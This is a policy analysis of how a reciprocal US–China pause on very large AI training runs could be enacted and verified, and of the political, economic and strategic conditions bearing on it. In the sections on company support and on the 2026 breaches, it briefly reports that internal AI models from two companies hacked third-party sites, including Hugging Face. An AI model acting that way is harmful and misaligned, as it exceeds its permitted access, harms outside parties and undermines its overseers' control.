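Suppose that on April 1, 2027, the American president and Xi Jinping announce that from July 1 to December 31, neither country will allow a training run above 10^27 operations, about half of what the largest runs in mid-2026 probably used. Their joint statement is a political commitment, which the president can make without a vote in Congress. It covers only civilian models and lets either side resume if it finds the other cheating.

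He then has three months to enlist the companies. He asks the six that signed the September 2026 accord to join a voluntary agreement under Section 708, and the attorney general publishes the necessary finding. He also orders agencies to stop buying from any developer that trains above the limit. The Commerce Department uses the Defense Production Act, if its reporting powers are still in force, to require regular reports on large training runs.

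The agreement should cover any run that a company plans to take above the limit, including runs already under way. If it only forbade companies to cross 10^27 operations, a company with a cluster of 100,000 chips could train throughout the pause and finish its model afterwards. At the speed assumed earlier for Biden's threshold, that cluster would perform about 6.4 × 10^26 operations in the 184 days of the pause.

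The president might prefer a binding regulation, but the normal process could take 210 days, longer than the pause itself. Mark and Scher describe up to 90 days of White House review, at least 30 days of public comment, and up to 90 more days of review. An agency can skip public comment in an emergency or when a rule concerns foreign affairs, but it would still need a statute that authorized the pause.

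Inspection would require more cooperation. American officials could inspect domestic sites under the Defense Production Act if its information-gathering powers were still in force, but the president has no clear power to make a private company admit Chinese inspectors. After the United States joined the treaty banning chemical weapons, Congress passed a law in 1998 that set out how international inspectors could enter American plants, with a warrant if the owner refused. Without a similar law for AI, each company would have to consent. Showing a Chinese inspector unpublished software could also count as an export to China, so the Commerce Department might have to license the visit.

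Suppose a seventh company never signed the agreement and starts a large training run in August. The president can cancel its federal contracts, but the company continues. The Commerce Department then orders it to stop under the Defense Production Act, and the company sues. A judge could suspend the order within weeks, probably because Congress had not clearly authorized it. The ruling might protect only that company, but a single large run would break the promise to China. China could then resume training, and the other six companies would have little reason to keep waiting. Customers of those six might also sue them for stopping together, though Section 708 of the Act would give the companies a good defense.

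The result would be different if Congress had passed a short law before July 1. The law could ban training runs above 10^27 operations until December 31, unless the president certified with evidence that a developer in China had started one. The seventh company could no longer argue that the president lacked authority, and would have to rely on weaker claims about speech or property. The other six would be obeying the law instead of agreeing with competitors. The law could also include the rules for foreign inspectors.

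On January 1, 2028, every company could resume training without permission. The president would need new promises from China and the companies to extend the pause under the voluntary plan. He would need another act of Congress to extend it under the statute, so opponents could end the pause by blocking a vote.

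## The political and strategic conditions for a reciprocal pause

By late 2026, most Americans thought AI was developing too fast and several leading AI companies wanted to slow down, but the Trump administration still opposed a pause. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 8. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes the remark.

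If Bessent meant this literally, a reciprocal pause depends on what China would do and whether the United States could verify it. Voters, companies and investors matter mainly because they affect how much agreeing would hurt a president politically.

### What voters want

Trump cannot run for president again, so public opinion influences him mostly through Republicans who still need votes. Nearly two thirds of adults think AI is moving too fast, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. An Ipsos poll in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) had a similar result, though Public Citizen campaigns for regulation and chose which polls to list.

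Some pollsters have also asked what the country should do. Balara (2025) reports a Fox News poll that made voters choose between caution and speed. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) compared safety measures with a ban and with leaving companies alone. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) covered superhuman AI.

| Poll | Dates and sample | Subject | Result |
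|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | September 2026, US adults | Pace of AI development | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |
| Pew Research Center | February 17–23, 2026, 5,119 adults | Pace of AI's advance | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| Ipsos | March 2026, Americans | Whether AI development needs to slow down | 66% agreed |
| Fox News | December 2025, registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
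| AI Policy Institute | June 10–11, 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Safety measures, an outright ban or no intervention | Majority for safety measures |
| Future of Life Institute | September 29–October 5, 2025, 2,000 adults | Whether anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

The Fox News result is the most awkward for the White House, because the question gave the race with China as a reason to move fast and only a fifth of voters chose that option. But "careful" is an appealing word, and many people who chose it might still oppose stopping. The Future of Life Institute's 64% includes both people who would allow superhuman AI once it was safe and people who would never allow it. The institute also wrote the 2023 pause letter, so it has an interest in the result.

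None of these questions covers a halt that China would join. A reciprocal pause might be more popular than a unilateral one because the United States would give up less, or less popular because it would require trusting the Chinese government.

Balara found that majorities across party, gender and age groups favored caution, though Democrats, women and voters under 30 were more likely to support a slower pace than Republicans, men and voters over 65. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Ortutay and Sanders also report that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue, so Republicans who ignore these voters may not lose them to Democrats.

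Opposition to data centres is separate from support for a pause. Some 61% of Americans, including 54% of Republicans, oppose a new data centre in their community, according to an Annenberg Public Policy Center poll cited in ChinaTechNews' *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026). Adding these opponents to the supporters of a pause would overstate demand for one, because someone who worries about electricity bills may be content for a company to train the same model in another state. Some supporters of a pause, meanwhile, may not object to a local data centre that runs hospital software.

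### Campaign money and the president's coalition

Both sides of the AI debate committed large sums before the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, including from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. These early figures don't cover the whole campaign.

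Transformer judged after the election that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups had done well. Those results should make members of Congress less afraid of the industry's money. They are weaker evidence about a pause, because candidates could win Public First Action's support by favouring disclosure rules and testing.

A split among Republicans could matter more to Trump than his opponents' victories, and there are signs of one. In May, Mark Beall's Townhall opinion column *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* urged the president to use his leverage over Beijing. Before the September summit, the Washington Examiner's *Tech insiders are building bunkers* went further, calling for a treaty to end "reckless competition" in AI. Both appeared in conservative outlets and presented Trump as well suited to achieve a deal.

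Vice President JD Vance has moved the other way, or at least raised a new objection. In 2025 he said he did not know whether the government could pause if China continued. In September 2026 he called the companies' proposals a "Trojan horse" for regulatory capture, according to ChinaTechNews. If China agreed to a pause, that would address his earlier concern but not the one about regulatory capture.

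Trump also depends on people who want to be tougher on China, and a pause would require them to trust Beijing. But the Australian Financial Review's *The Trump-Xi Truce Shows Who Really Holds the Leverage* (2025) describes an administration full of China hawks whose advice the president's "deal-making instincts" routinely override. If a split in the coalition convinced Trump that he could make a deal and keep most of his supporters, a pause would not need a majority behind it.

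### What company support can achieve

Company support would make a pause much easier to carry out, because the federal government has no clear legal power to order one and would need the developers' consent. Company support would also make it harder for officials to argue that a slowdown would ruin the industry.

OpenAI and Anthropic have already shown that they can pause training temporarily. In July 2026, both disclosed that internal models had hacked third-party sites. According to the Center for American Progress, both paused training on their new models and largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. Anthropic also said the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible."

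A shared pause is harder because, according to Leicht and Singer, the industry would have to agree on a standard, find a way to check compliance, and get the government to remove legal barriers and bind any company that refused. Leicht warns that if even one major developer carries on, "we still face almost as much risk." Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already declined to support a slowdown.

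Company support has not won over the president and may have hurt the cause. Trump attacked Amodei by name. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Fortune that regulation can only benefit large laboratories, since they can afford the lawyers and safety teams it requires. That criticism applies less to a pause than to the pacing and evaluators the companies have asked for, which would let the leading laboratories keep training.

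### How much the economy depends on AI

The more the economy relies on AI investment, the more a president risks by slowing that investment. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of American output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. That figure includes ordinary office computers as well as AI servers, and it does not subtract imported equipment. Without the AI boom, other industries would have used some of the money and electricity. AI's true contribution to growth was therefore probably well below 92%, though still large.

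Stock moves on September 14, the first trading day after Amodei's essay, give a rough idea of how investors thought a slowdown would affect companies. Nvidia and other chipmakers fell more than 3%, according to ChinaTechNews, but Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, rose, possibly because investors thought a slowdown would let them spend less on chips. CrowdStrike and other cybersecurity firms gained 15% or more, presumably because the warnings about models that can hack had made their products look more necessary. A 3% fall is small, but few investors can have expected Trump to agree to a slowdown.

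Share prices later had much larger falls without any pause in AI development. The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) that the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on November 5, ending about 12% below its October record. Reuters attributed the sell-off to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and the chance that the Democrats' victory would slow data-centre construction.

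These losses could make a president either less or more willing to agree to a pause. He might not want to give nervous investors more bad news. But companies struggling to pay for their next data centres might welcome a halt that also applied to their competitors, and a pause would put less at risk if the boom had already shrunk. The first effect seems stronger in the short term, since a president would get the blame for a crash that followed his announcement.

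A freeze on data-centre construction would reduce the investment behind this growth far more directly than a six-month limit on the largest training runs would.

### Whether the 2026 breaches changed official positions

The best precedent for a crisis leading to an agreement is the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. Before the crisis, American and Soviet negotiators had achieved nothing substantial on nuclear weapons, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. Within nine months, they had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

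A crisis that nearly caused a nuclear war led to the ban, but it covered only tests in the air, in space and underwater, which each side could easily detect. The two governments could not agree on how to inspect for underground tests, so both kept carrying them out.

The AI breaches of 2026 were far milder, and there is little sign that they changed any senior official's view of a pause. Bessent is a good test, because he led the AI talks with China and spoke about the subject often:

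- In April, he told the Wall Street Journal that "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over," as quoted in *MAD problem*.
- In May, before the breaches became public, he named weaponization and "runaway AI" as the two risks that leaders had to address.
- In late August, he proposed guardrails to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists.
- On September 8, he ruled out a pause because of China.

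Bessent was already worried about losing control of AI, and still opposed stopping development after companies had shown that this could happen. After the breaches, the United States proposed a channel for reporting serious incidents. The proposal was a direct response to this kind of accident, and the breaches probably helped bring it about.

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the administration was "mugged by reality" into creating a secret licensing system for frontier models. But OpenAI and Anthropic did not disclose their breaches until July, so those disclosures cannot explain Trump's June 2 order on voluntary reviews or the Commerce Department's June 12 decision to block Anthropic's two models. Officials may have been responding to what the models could do in tests.

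In Congress, the breaches mostly gave new arguments to members who already wanted rules, such as Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Some state attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face.

China would also have to learn from an incident. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that Chinese leaders have never been through an AI crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Beall writes that when he raised the Cold War precedent in Beijing, a Chinese counterpart answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Leicht and Singer think the Chinese government may change its mind once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. If they are right, an accident in a Chinese laboratory could do more to bring about a reciprocal pause than another accident in California.

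### Whether a large lead helps

A large American lead would make a pause safer for the United States. Suppose inspectors need three months to discover a secret Chinese training programme, and American companies then need another month to get back to full speed. If China makes four months of progress in that time, a seven-month American lead shrinks to three months, while a three-month lead becomes a one-month deficit.

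Both starting points are realistic. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, said in May that people used to put China about seven months behind the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. The lowest estimate of the gap that Reuters reported in December was 90 days.

But a large lead also makes a pause less attractive to both governments. Trump has said he would rather not cooperate while the United States is ahead, and a bigger lead gives him more to protect. Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior rival, according to Tong Zhao, an arms-control expert at the Carnegie Endowment quoted in *MAD problem*. China's 19th-century "unequal treaties" with foreign powers have made its officials wary of any deal that could lock the country into second place.

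As the US lead over China shrinks, China has less reason to fear a freeze and the United States has less to gain from racing, but cheating becomes more dangerous. Gan analyses the extreme case of two equal countries and finds that an agreement holds only if a cheater would need a long lead to gain a decisive advantage, because the other side needs time to notice and respond. A pause can therefore work when the lead is small, but only if cheating is detected quickly.

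In Gan's model, slowing down first and negotiating later is also dangerous. A leader whose research moves more slowly than the follower's own research will be overtaken unless it finishes first. Even a slowdown that preserves the lead leaves less time to catch up with a party that later cheats. Domestic pacing rules could therefore raise global risk if they used up the time a later agreement would need.

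### Whether China would refuse

The administration argues that the United States is in an AI race with China, and it assumes that China would refuse a reciprocal pause. Nobody has tested that assumption in public, since there is no evidence that the US government has ever proposed such a pause.

The Chinese government's statements support Bessent to some extent. Its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for pacing as "fearmongering". The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that focuses on nuclear deterrence, argues that China knows it is behind in models and hardware and would gain by slowing others down while it speeds up. On this view, China might sign an agreement and then break it.

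Some evidence also suggests that China is not racing in the way American officials assume. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that, at least in public, China is not obviously talking or acting as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. But American talk of a race might push it to try. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the American fear to a 2017 Chinese plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and argues that the race narrative may misrepresent China's priorities. However, a country that wants to lead in factories and software may still want the strongest possible models, and public statements would not reveal a secret superintelligence programme.

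Beijing may also have a self-interested reason to consider a pause. The Center for American Progress argues that an out-of-control AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and that Chinese leaders probably think an American laboratory is the most likely source. If so, a pause that stopped American companies would have some value for China even if it also stopped Chinese ones.

Some of the pressure to race has nothing to do with China. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, points out that AI companies often cite China as the reason they cannot stop, but seem to face the fiercest pressure from one another. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) questions whether giving up regulation to win the race would bring significant security gains. That question matters for a reciprocal pause because an official who believes that "whoever wins AI, wins"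 has little reason to accept an outcome in which neither country wins.

The evidence does not show that China would agree to a pause. But the claim that "the Chinese won't pause" is a prediction, and the administration could learn a good deal about whether it is true by asking China.

### Confidence that cheating would be seen

Even if China were willing to pause, its compliance would have to be verifiable. Singer describes the science of verifying AI agreements as "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

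The National Institute for Public Policy raises the more basic objection that arms-control inspectors can count weapons against a cap, but have nothing comparable to count for AI because it is a general-purpose technology. The institute also describes the contest with China as competition over industrial inputs, which partly undermines its objection because inspectors can count inputs such as chips and electricity.

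To reach the six-month limit of 10^27 operations in the earlier example, a cheat would need about 157,000 of the chips used there, running for the whole six months. With cooling, they might draw some 220 megawatts, as much as 180,000 American homes. A site that size is hard to hide from satellites and intelligence agencies, though a government could spread the work over several smaller sites.

Better algorithms are a bigger problem. At the rates Barnett cites, six months of progress could cut the number of chips needed for the same capability to between 20,000 and 90,000, and satellites cannot detect that progress. Inspectors could therefore have reasonable confidence in a short pause on very large runs, but much less in one that lasted for years. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A", as Gan describes it, would have the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, stop development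 at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. That would require a far better way to monitor research than either country has now.

China would also need reassurance. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could show rivals that it would not use powerful AI to trample on their interests. It focuses on the government rather than companies partly because the military may buy the most strategically important systems. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A pause covering only civilian models would be the easiest for a president to promise, but it might leave Beijing worried about these contracts.

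### Two plans for getting China to agree

The Center for American Progress published its plan before the September talks between the United States and China. The center did not expect a treaty, but it wanted the United States to begin with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack, take Chinese questions, and then ask directly whether China was open to developing ways to pace AI.

| Proposed result | What the governments had announced by late November |
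|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | A channel for reporting incidents |
| A narrow definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require pacing | Nothing |
| A regular working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | A dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November |
| A joint declaration that research on alignment and control should be public | Nothing, though Bessent expected the two sides to share testing methods |
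| A presidential statement on loss of control, with a commitment to discuss pacing | Separate remarks about guardrails and human control, with no commitment on pacing |

The governments adopted the parts that did not limit AI development. The most important gap is the lack of a definition of when AI development becomes dangerous, since neither country can promise to slow down at that point without specifying it. China had already offered an opening when its state broadcaster published a post calling for the talks to separate genuine security threats from technological competition. Many observers took the post as a signal of Beijing's conditions.

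The post also called for the United States to show that any rules applied equally to American companies, and to allow third-party audits. The Center for American Progress thinks this condition is easier to meet than it sounds. The United States had already restricted Anthropic's models, while its voluntary review framework exempted Chinese open-weight models. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028.

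In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), law professor Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to encourage a mutual deal. The threat would make refusing a deal more expensive for China than accepting one. Trade restrictions could also serve as a penalty if China later cheated, and they are easier to reverse than sales of advanced chips.

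Trump would have trouble making that threat believable. In September he and Xi agreed to more favourable tariffs on $30 billion worth of goods (Parks, 2026, *US and China make deal cutting tariffs*). To carry it out, he would have to reverse a policy he had just celebrated for the sake of a pause he opposes.

Tariffs are also awkward to use as leverage with China. Brookings' *The hidden tradeoffs of using Trump’s tariffs as leverage with China* (2026) describes a stack of tariffs under different legal authorities, each with its own coverage and exemptions. The Supreme Court has ruled out one of the fastest ways to add more. Chinese goods can also reach American buyers through third countries, a problem US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer discussed on December 3 (Furman 2026, *Jamieson Greer at the IOP Forum*). China could retaliate by cutting off rare earths again.

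A government coerced into an agreement also has more reason to cheat than one that shares the fear behind it, so a deal obtained through threats would need stricter inspection. Many Chinese officials would also see such a deal as another unequal treaty. The obstacle Salib and Goldstein identify is real, but a threat alone does not remove it, because China would still be second. A deal that let China catch up in some respects, for example by setting the limit slightly above the best American models, might need a smaller threat.

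The two plans rest on different views of why China might refuse. The Center for American Progress assumes that Chinese leaders may share the fear of losing control and need a chance to say so. Salib and Goldstein assume that China cares more about its position in the race. The first plan requires very little to try. Trying it first would be sensible, because China's answers would show whether the second plan's pressure was necessary.

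Outside experts had modest expectations of either approach. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, expected "little agreement" from the September summit. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) added in its headline that the two presidents shouldn't be counted out either. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement was unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks. Events that autumn fit Campbell's forecast best. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, had similarly considered preventing misuse by non-state actors the most promising area for early cooperation, which would not require either country to slow its own laboratories.

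### Accepting an offer and making one

Accepting a pause would be easier for Washington than proposing one. If Xi offered at the G20 summit in Miami to halt all training runs above 10^27 operations for six months, with inspectors in both countries, Bessent could no longer say that the Chinese won't pause. To refuse, the administration would have to argue that China would cheat or admit that it would rather keep racing than accept a tie.

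If China offered a reciprocal pause, public opinion and company support would matter most. Trump would have to explain a refusal, since many voters and the heads of several AI companies might want him to accept. A small American lead would make the offer more attractive, as long as officials believed they could catch a violation within weeks. Trump could also present the pause as a concession he had won from Xi.

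Proposing a pause requires more conviction than accepting one. The president would be telling investors that the technology behind much of the country's growth was too dangerous to keep developing, with no guarantee that China would agree. Beijing might demand something in return, such as access to Nvidia's best chips. A president would probably take those risks only if he thought the danger was serious, and in September Trump was calling the danger a hoax. A much worse accident might change his mind. Otherwise, an American offer is most likely to come from a later president.

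Congress has not asked for that offer either. In September, Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. They wanted guardrails and global standards for developing, testing and using frontier models, which could but need not include a limit on training.

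American negotiators could, without accepting or proposing a pause, privately ask their Chinese counterparts what evidence of danger would make them stop and what proof they would want that American companies had stopped too. Asking would not commit the United States to anything. As of early December, there was no public sign that anyone had asked.
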